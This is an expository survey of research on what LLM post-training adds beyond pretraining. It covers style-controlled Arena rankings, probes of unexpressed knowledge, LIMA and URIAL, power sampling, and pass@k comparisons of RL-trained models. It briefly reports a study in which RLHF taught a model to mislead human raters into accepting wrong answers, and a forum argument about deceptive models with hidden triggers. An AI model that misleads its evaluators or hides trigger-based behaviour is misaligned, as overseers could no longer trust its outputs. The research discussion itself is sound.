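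The study has two weak points. Its human ratings left out coding prompts, since crowd workers can't review code reliably, so there is no human rating to compare with the flat coding score. And Natural Questions counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly. A model trained on chat transcripts may well write a full sentence when the reference answer is just "Frank Sinatra", so part of the fall could be due to format. Training on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs from ChatGPT raised the scores to 22% and 27%, but those pairs taught both brevity and facts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Format is a less likely explanation for the lack of any gain on the multiple-choice exam. The finding concerns ordinary chat transcripts, though, and distillation on long worked solutions has since done better.

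Correctness can also rise without a matching rise in human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a run in which a model was rewarded for matching the true answer. The model got more answers right, but human approval, measured on 160 questions, rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the reward did not depend on the explanations, which stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure". Under the ordinary, imperfect reward, both approval and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much more.

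### Taking style out of the votes

If raters reward layout, a statistician can try to estimate by how much and subtract it. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks for a vote. Its ranking gives each model a strength β and fits those strengths so that

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right)

comes as close as possible to the recorded votes. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model in RLHF uses the same formula for single answers.

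In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each z is a difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each γ is the weight that voters give it. The length difference is a fraction of the two answers' total length, so 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The regression can separate strength from style because a model's answer is longer than its opponent's in some contests and shorter in others. If one model always wrote exactly twice as much as its opponents, the votes on its answers couldn't separate its strength from the effect of length, and its corrected strength would depend on the length weight estimated from contests between other models.

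In a later fit, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a weight of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. Between two models of equal strength, an answer one unit longer on the normalized length scale has a 56% chance of winning, and an answer one unit higher on headings has a 50.7% chance. If model A is stronger than model B by 0.3 but B's answers are two units longer, A wins only about 46% of the votes. A plain ranking then puts B ahead, while the corrected ranking puts A ahead.

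The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. Length mattered far more than formatting. The 2025 version also corrected for emoji and tone, which lowered Grok-3's rank and raised Claude 3.7's. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask the model to insult them.

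Other studies found similar preferences. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that people and models both favour lists, bold text and emoji, and that training data with less than 1% biased examples is enough to instil such a preference. RLHF will pass these preferences on to the language model unless developers correct for them.

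Arena still ranks models this way, but with more terms in the regression. Since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its ranking has included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons midway. Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, so the regression now has a term for each bias. A separate ranking of AI agents, which opened in June 2026, uses behaviour such as file downloads and retries, not just votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time.

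Li and colleagues point out that their style-control analysis is observational, and that worked reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. If stronger models write more because they explain more, subtracting the effect of length also subtracts some ability, and adding more terms to the analysis won't fix this. Randomly varying the length of otherwise equivalent answers would give a cleaner estimate of length's effect. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made a similar correction to an automatic ranking and found that it then agreed better with Chatbot Arena, but Arena voters also favor longer answers, so the agreement is weak evidence for the correction.

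Selective reporting can also inflate a model's rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents companies that tested models privately on the site and reported only some of the scores. If a company enters ten equally good variants and chance moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

Arena ranks finished products, which is its main limitation for studying what training adds. A model's score after style control still reflects instruction following, willingness to answer and everything else voters like, along with differences in pretraining. Applying the method to two post-trained versions of one base model would be more informative.

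### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

The comparisons so far give indirect evidence of a gap between what a model has learned and what it writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of gap directly in *Inside-Out*. To assess how well a model knows a fact, they pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one. They define K as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score, and a K of 1 means full knowledge.

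K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the chance that it writes the answer or the chance that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the network's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a question and an answer). The researchers trained the probe on separate questions. If the probe's K is higher than every external K, the network holds information that its outputs don't convey.

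The researchers tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For every question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The two correct and four incorrect candidates formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking candidates by the probability of writing each answer put three pairs in the right order (K = 0.375), ranking them by the "True" question put five in the right order (0.625), and ranking them with the probe put all eight in the right order.

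The probe also did better in every combination of model and question type, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

That result complicates any definition based on a sampling budget. The model can't produce those answers in 1,000 attempts, yet the network already contains information about them, which a little training might bring out. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, although a perfect selector would have reached 44.3% with the same samples. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the list, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct 32.0% of the time.

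However, recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, and some of the 9% could be luck. The models never produced a correct answer to 56% of the questions, so the probe picked out the added answer in about one in six of those cases. Random choice would do equally well if there were five distinct wrong answers, but would succeed only about 1% of the time if there were 100. The measured gap also depends on which external scores the researchers tried, and a better way of asking the models could narrow it.

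All three models had already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether post-training narrows or widens the gap. Running it on a base model and its post-trained version would show this. If external K rose and internal K didn't change, training would have improved communication. If internal K also rose, that would suggest the model had stored new facts.

### What fixed-answer tests leave out

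Scores on tests with fixed answers also depend on how well a model follows instructions and matches the expected format, as the chatty answers on DROP and Natural Questions show. Putting solved examples in the prompt reduces this problem, and so does grading by meaning instead of exact wording. But even a fair test of whether an answer is right doesn't measure how well the model explains it.

Clear explanation may itself be an ability. *The RLHF Book* (Manning) argues that style can't be separated from information and has value of its own, since a good retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. An exam gives the same mark to a model that solves an equation in three cryptic lines and one that makes the solution clear to a beginner. GPT-4 could therefore have become much better at teaching even though its average score stayed flat. Preference votes can't show whether it did, because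 readers also like explanations that are wrong. A better test would give each version's explanations to a different group of students and then measure how well the students solve new problems.

Recent studies that measure both human preference and test scores for a base model and its post-trained version are hard to find, so InstructGPT remains the fullest example. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that preferences didn't correlate with measures of knowledge, safety or instruction following, but its judges were language models, not people. A modern repeat of the InstructGPT comparison would need raters who know enough to catch mistakes. It would also need a well-prompted base model, because raters reject an unprompted one's answers before considering their content.

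## Recovering trained behaviour from the base model with little or no training

A well-prompted base model can also provide evidence about what post-training taught. Suppose a base model rambles when asked how to poach an egg, while its post-trained version gives clear steps. If the base model gives the same steps when three sample conversations are placed before the question, post-training can't have taught it to poach eggs. The same reasoning applies if a handful of training examples or a different way of choosing tokens is enough to produce those steps.

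Recovering a trained behaviour from the base model is evidence that the model already had the ability only if the recovered behaviour matches the trained one in substance as well as style, and the prompt or training used to recover it doesn't supply the ability. A prompt that includes the answer, for example, could recover the behaviour even if the base model lacked the ability. Most disputes over this kind of evidence are about whether one of these conditions holds.

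### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. They reasoned that, if so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

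To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, and called the resulting model LIMA. They took 750 examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote or adapted the other 250, keeping the requests varied and the answers uniform in style. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of the RLHF-tuned text-davinci-003 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. This last comparison is the most informative because the other models had different pretraining.

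A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objects that the LIMA results include no benchmark tests. It also argues that a small set of examples can't make a model honest, because the same examples fit a deceptive character who behaves well until some trigger. One reader replied that ruling out bad answers was never part of the hypothesis. That seems right, and LIMA answered only 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely. But the complaint about benchmarks is serious, because crowd workers had also liked the models that imitated ChatGPT's style without its accuracy.

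Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to GSM8K school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o's preferences are therefore poor evidence that two models have the same abilities.

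They also varied the number of examples, up to 10,000, on maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Scores followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6, so a model scoring 30% after 100 examples would reach 48% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. (The law has to fail before the score reaches 100%.) Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall.

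This is strong evidence against the corollary that a small general set of examples is enough for every task. It is weaker evidence that the extra examples created an ability, because a model that went from solving a problem in 2 of 100 attempts to solving it in 80 of 100 would also produce a rising curve. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't measure how often the base model succeeded over many attempts. The distinction between formatting and reasoning errors is also not entirely clear. It relies on GPT-4o's labels, and across four versions of the model, total maths errors tracked formatting errors (r² = 0.93) almost as closely as reasoning errors (r² = 0.98).

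Another of their experiments used 100 news events that happened after the model's pretraining data ended. The researchers trained the model on each event and then asked a question that needed one more step, such as who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. The base model got 37% of these right, and a copy that had first practised multi-step questions about older facts got 55%. When the researchers put the event in the prompt instead of training on it, the base model got 34% and the practised copy got 71%. The practice contained none of the new facts, so it must have improved how the model used them. When the event wasn't in the prompt, the model got the new facts from fine-tuning, which refutes the strongest reading of the hypothesis, that all knowledge comes from pretraining.

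### Prompts and a new output layer

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, a prompting method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It places 1,011 tokens before the user's question, consisting of a description of a helpful assistant and three sample answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the model's answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, while its officially fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B also did slightly better with the prompt than after RLHF (4.74 against 4.67), but the weaker Llama-2-7B did slightly worse (4.33 against 4.47).

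Lin and colleagues also had a chat model write an answer, then gave the base model the answer up to each position and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Many of the exceptions were words such as "However" and "Thank". Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the hypothesis, but the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written. Once the chat model has written "3 dozen at $68 per dozen comes to", the base model only has to do the multiplication, so the test doesn't show whether it would have set up the calculation itself.

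The gap between base models prompted with URIAL and their tuned versions is larger for newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which models answer a question and a follow-up and are scored out of 10. Llama-2-70B averaged 7.11 with URIAL and 7.20 after official tuning, while Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after tuning. The GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI let them test, averaged 6.50 with URIAL, and the released GPT-4 averaged 8.99. Part of the gap comes from the prompt, whose examples contain no follow-up questions. On first questions alone, GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 and the released model 8.96. Adding follow-ups to the examples helped Llama-3.1-8B but still left it more than a point behind its tuned version.

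Some of URIAL's success came from decoding settings rather than its prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples, provided that decoding always picked the most likely token and discouraged repetition. URIAL raised this only to 7.00. This supports the elicitation account, since changing a setting gives the model even less help than a prompt does. But the official tuned version scored 8.06, and adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30.

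Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a base model could reproduce what its chat version writes. They found that a single chat answer combines points that the base model spreads over several answers. On disputed yes-or-no questions, the base model usually argues one side, while the chat model gives both. They then tried to get the chat model's answers out of the base model by prompting. They measured the similarity of two answers as the number of word stems they share divided by the number of distinct stems across the two. On one set of open-ended questions, the closest of five base-model answers scored 0.33 against the chat model's answer, while two answers from the chat model averaged 0.34 against each other. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

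Lake and colleagues got this close by putting a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question into the prompt. The result shows that the base model can write in the chat model's style when given the points to make, but not that it would have chosen those points itself. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and neither set of questions tested maths or coding.

Another approach is to train only part of the model. A language model's last layer converts its internal state into a score for each possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only this layer of a base model to imitate the chat version. They call whatever this recovers superficial knowledge. Training this layer alone removed all the toxic and unsafe answers that their tests detected, and on average it recovered 78% of the chat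 version's gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain in maths.

On GSM8K, the base Llama-2-7B scored 3.7%, compared with 14.0% with the new output layer and 23.0% for the chat model. With URIAL it scored only 4.9%, even though graders had rated its prompted answers nearly as highly as the chat model's. In a bakery problem, the model with the new layer copied the chat model's orderly layout and worked out each cost correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The gap between the new-layer model and the chat model suggests that tuning also changed some of the computation in earlier layers. But changing only the last layer isn't necessarily a small change, because that layer has about 131 million parameters in Llama-2-7B, and training it on the chat model's outputs could have taught the model more than style.

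### Sampling the base model differently

Reinforcement learning on checked answers improves reasoning more than chat tuning does, so recovering its gains is a harder test. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to recover them without training, examples or an answer checker. They favour complete texts that are already likely under the base model, sampling each text y in proportion to p₀(y)^α, where p₀ is the base model's probability and α is 4. If one solution is twice as likely as another under the base model, it becomes 16 times as likely.

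The usual way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. This can favour a different step than power sampling does. Suppose a model starts with step A 40% of the time, which leads to one solution, and with step B 60% of the time, which leads to three equally likely solutions. With α = 2, low temperature squares the probability of each step, giving A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so B is favoured. Power sampling squares the probability of each whole solution, giving A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is favoured because it leads to the single most likely solution.

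No one can add up the probabilities of every possible text, so Karan and Du use a random search. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it and compares the two versions. It always keeps a sufficiently likely rewrite and sometimes keeps a less likely one. It tries ten rewrites for each block. For answers of about 700 tokens, this takes roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and the multiple grows with answer length.

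They compared the method with training the same models on maths problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly on competition maths (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
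| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500, but low temperature alone recovered 67%. Power sampling also beat the reinforcement-learning model on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but that model's reinforcement learning had covered only maths. Another of the three models tested, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been post-trained, and GRPO raised its MATH500 score by less than one point, so beating GRPO on that model means little.

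Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that, with the reward R(y) = β(α − 1) log p₀(y), ideal reinforcement learning produces exactly the distribution that power sampling aims for. The model's own confidence takes the place of the answer checker. If power sampling works as well as reinforcement learning with a real checker, the checker can't have added much information about which solutions are right.

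Talwar and colleagues also found that the samplers don't reach that distribution with a realistic amount of computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster by developing many partial answers at once, but in one run with 64 partial answers, the final answers had only six distinct beginnings. A simple search that repeatedly kept the likeliest partial answers produced most of the gain. When Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match the intended distribution more closely, the gains were inconsistent. Karan and Du's explanation is therefore doubtful, but their results are still evidence of elicitation, because the simple search also uses only the base model's probabilities.

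Confidence is a much weaker guide on harder problems. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) tested ways of choosing an answer from eight solutions written by the same model. Giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned higher probability did worse than taking the most common answer in all six comparisons on contest maths and physics, by up to 18 points.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling against stronger reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, across three pairs of models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Their baseline was sampling at a fairly low temperature, which explains part of the difference from Karan and Du's result. On AIME, a much harder contest, power sampling gave no consistent gain. It also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%.

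A smaller intervention recovered part of the gain in Qwen3-4B, which solved 10.0% of AIME problems per attempt before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after it. The trained model always began with the word "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. One word can't add any mathematical knowledge, so this looks like pure elicitation. The effect may be fragile, though, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs.

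Letting the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' top choices differed recovered much more of the gain. The score rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. This changed only about 4% of tokens, but answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model still chose around 250 tokens per answer. When the base model began with "Alright" and used its own top choice at the points of disagreement, it scored 14.7%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model stops to check, cut the score to 4.5%.

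The borrowed choices therefore contain something that reinforcement learning added, at least about when to change direction. This also weakens the argument from Lin and colleagues' token counts, because two models can agree on 96% of tokens and still differ greatly in how many problems they solve.

### Measuring the help in bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts changes that seem small in different ways, such as a thousand examples, a 1,011-token prompt and a new output layer, on one scale. For a task such as GSM8K and a target score such as 70%, it defines the task's complexity, C(T), as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches that score. A program that solves word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to handle both language and arithmetic.

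Next they let the program use a model's weights θ without counting their length. The shortest program that now reaches the target has length C(T | θ). The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ).

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that C(T | θ) is small for many complex tasks, even when the target score is high.

No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs and measure their length. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain adjustments to the weights, and others contain training examples that they use to fine-tune the model before the test. The researchers compress prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well takes up little space. Each length is an upper limit, because a shorter program might exist. Some of their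 results for pretrained models follow, where BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference and IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that software can check.

| Model | Task | Program size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 499 bytes | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 0.6 megabytes | 67.6% |
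| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 3 megabytes | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% |

Olmo3-32B scored under 30% on GSM8K without help. A 545-byte program, about the length of a short paragraph, more than doubled that score, and one 277 times as long added only six more points. Both sides of the earlier dispute can therefore be right. Supporters of the hypothesis point to the large gain from very little information, while Raghavendra and colleagues point to how much more it takes to keep improving. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of score against program length rather than setting a cutoff below which a program counts as superficial.

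They also dispute Chen and colleagues' use of the output layer to define superficial knowledge. On Olmo3-7B, retraining that layer took a longer program than other methods did and gave a lower score. If a short prompt can bring out reasoning that a retrained output layer can't, that layer's failure doesn't show that the model lacked the reasoning.

The gigabyte estimate is probably far too high. It comes to about 16 bits for each of SmolLM3's 3 billion weights, which suggests that the program contains a new copy of the whole model. The new weights came from fine-tuning on a dataset of about 30 million bits. A program of about 4 megabytes, containing that dataset and the training code, should be able to recreate them.

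After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made almost no difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it. But post-training would also reduce that information if it taught the model something new, because the weights would then contain what the program would otherwise have to supply. Developers had also included the GSM8K and IFEval training sets in the post-training of these models. Post-trained SmolLM3 scored 82.8% on GSM8K, 24 points more than any program achieved with the pretrained version, and the study doesn't establish how much information is needed to close that gap.

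The definition also doesn't account for how long a program runs. A short program containing the rules of Go and a learning algorithm could play against itself for months until it became superhuman. The definition would therefore count superhuman Go as a simple task even without a pretrained model, although an untrained network can't play Go well. A short program is good evidence of elicitation only if it also does little computation. The prompts easily meet that condition, and fine-tuning on a small set of examples mostly does.

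### Elicitation without superficiality

Lambert accepts much of this evidence but rejects the hypothesis. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he argues that post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already contains. He compares the base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The team then gains more from a season of work on aerodynamics than it usually does from a new chassis. As an example from language models, he cites a second version of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

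Lambert objects to the word "superficial". Reinforcement learning on maths problems can lead a base model to write long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of other tests, and he doesn't regard that as a change of format. He also answers the argument that datasets of up to 14 million maths examples support the view that post-training teaches skills. He says that most of the gain from such datasets comes early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can do better still. He grants that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks it is usually safer to assume that the model saw them in pretraining.

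That assumption is reasonable for a developer choosing what to try next, but it isn't evidence about any particular skill. Using only a few thousand problems can still involve far more training than it seems, because the model attempts each one many times. Lambert also counts the last, high-quality part of pretraining as post-training, so some of the gains he describes may come from new material. The analogy has the same weakness, since a new wing adds something the car didn't have.

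*LIMO* (Ye et al., 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reported large gains on contest maths from fine-tuning on about 800 and 1,000 worked solutions, respectively. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list both among the evidence that adapting a model takes little data. However, both teams started from a model that had already been post-trained. The s1 solutions came from a Gemini model that Google had trained to reason at length, and the LIMO team chose many of its solutions from the output of strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

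Even a small set of such solutions can carry a lot of information. A thousand solutions of 5,000 tokens each contain 5 million tokens. If the student gained only half a bit from each token, it would gain 2.5 million bits, about half of what Thinking Machines estimated for the whole R1-Zero run. Much of that information would concern wording, but some could describe methods the student didn't know. If the researchers instead picked the best of the student's 1,000 attempts at each problem, each choice would supply at most about 10 bits, or 10,000 bits for 1,000 problems. Both datasets would contain 1,000 solutions, but only the teacher's could include a method that never appeared in the student's attempts.

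A fairer test would be to train one copy of the student on the teacher's solutions and another on the student's own correct solutions to the same problems. If both copies improved equally, the teacher's text would have added little. If only the first improved, it may have learned a new method or just picked up the teacher's habit of checking its work, and researchers would have to read the solutions to find out which. The test also leaves out problems the student never solves, where a teacher is most likely to add something new.

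## Sampling the same model many times before and after training

Researchers have a model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times to find the ones it never solves. Doing this before and after reinforcement learning shows whether the trained model solves any problems that the starting model didn't solve in the same number of attempts. Much of the dispute about RLVR depends on this comparison.

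### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a model attempts a problem n times and c of the attempts are correct. The obvious estimate of pass@k puts c/n in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, but for k above 1 this comes out too low on average. The standard estimator, which comes from research on code generation, avoids the bias. It considers every possible group of k attempts out of the n and works out what fraction of the groups contain at least one correct answer:

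pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so C(n − c, k) counts the groups that contain only wrong answers. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%, while the obvious estimate gives 49%.

When k equals n, there is only one group, so each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. A problem that the model solves once in 128 attempts on average has a 63% chance of counting as solved at k = n = 128. So the same model will solve some of the hardest problems in one run but not in another.

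Researchers plot pass@k against k for both versions of a model, and the two curves often cross. On a test of ten problems, for example, the base model might solve each problem in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves eight of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other two. At k = 1 the trained model leads by 72% to 5%, but it can never score above 80%. The base model overtakes it at k = 32 and is close to 100% at k = 128. A crossover can only happen if training has lowered the success rate on at least one problem, which ideal reweighting of the base model's answers would not do.

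### Where the curves cross

In the best-known study of this kind, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with RLVR-trained versions that other teams had released. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The six tests ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME24, a set of 30 hard contest problems. They mostly drew 128 attempts per problem on the larger tests and 1,024 on the two small contest sets. They gave both versions of a model the same prompt, without solved examples.

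The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME24, but their base models still overtook them. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems, although the starting models there had already been through some post-training.

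Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each version solved. On AIME24, with 1,024 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version solved the same 63.3% of the problems. The base model also solved another 13.3%, or four problems, and the trained model solved no others. On MATH500, with 128 attempts, both solved the same 92.4%, only the base model solved another 3.6%, and only the trained model solved another 1.0%. That 1.0% is five problems, all of which the base model solved when it got 1,024 attempts.

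They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tracked its scores during training. The table gives these scores as percentages for the training problems and for 821 held-out problems from the same source.

| Training steps | Training set, pass@1 | Training set, pass@256 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
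| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell throughout training, but most of the fall on held-out problems came after step 150. From then on, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the held-out ones, so the model was mostly fitting the 2,000 problems in its training set. Some of the lost coverage may come from repeating such a small set. Early in training, the trained and base models were closer to tied. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

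To test whether the trained model's solutions were new, the researchers had the base and trained models each write 16 solutions to two AIME24 problems, then measured the perplexity of those solutions under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each token. It is 1 for text the model predicts with certainty and higher for less predictable text. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own lower-perplexity solutions.

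Low perplexity under the base model is weak evidence that it would have written the trained model's solutions. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains ten key tokens to which the base model gives a probability of only 1% each, and it gives every other token 95%. The perplexity is 1.10, hardly above the 1.05 it would be if every token had a probability of 95%, yet the base model would produce all ten key tokens only once in 10^20 attempts.

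By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along the whole curve. This control shows that repeated sampling can detect an expansion in capability. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can do. But DeepSeek had also trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, starting from a far larger base model. The comparison shows that a 7-billion-parameter model didn't find these patterns through its own exploration, but it doesn't show whether the larger model did.

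In the forum thread *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a commenter pointed out that many commercial reasoning models mix reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. A clean test at that scale would compare DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues considered this, but their copy of R1-Zero produced about 50 tokens a second. At that speed, 1,024 attempts at every AIME24 problem, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 70 days in total. They tested Mistral's Magistral-Medium instead. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), it solved about seven more AIME24 problems than its starting model, and the gap shrank steadily as k grew. In slides for a conference talk, Yue and colleagues restrict their claim to current RLVR in the open-source community, and list larger training runs, better exploration and tool use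 as possible ways past the limit.

### Which problems a model gains and loses

Two models can have the same pass@k but solve different problems. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore sort problems into four groups: those both versions of a model solve at least once, those only the trained version solves (gains), those only the starting version solves (losses), and those neither solves. They gave the models in the table between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the test. The tests covered maths, science, code, logic puzzles and factual questions.

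| Trained model | Both | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Wu and colleagues calculate a retention rate, the share of the starting model's solved problems that the trained model still solves. They also calculate a discovery rate, the share of the trained model's solved problems that the starting model did not solve. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, the retention rate is 93% (2,388 of 2,563) and the discovery rate is 2% (48 of 2,436).

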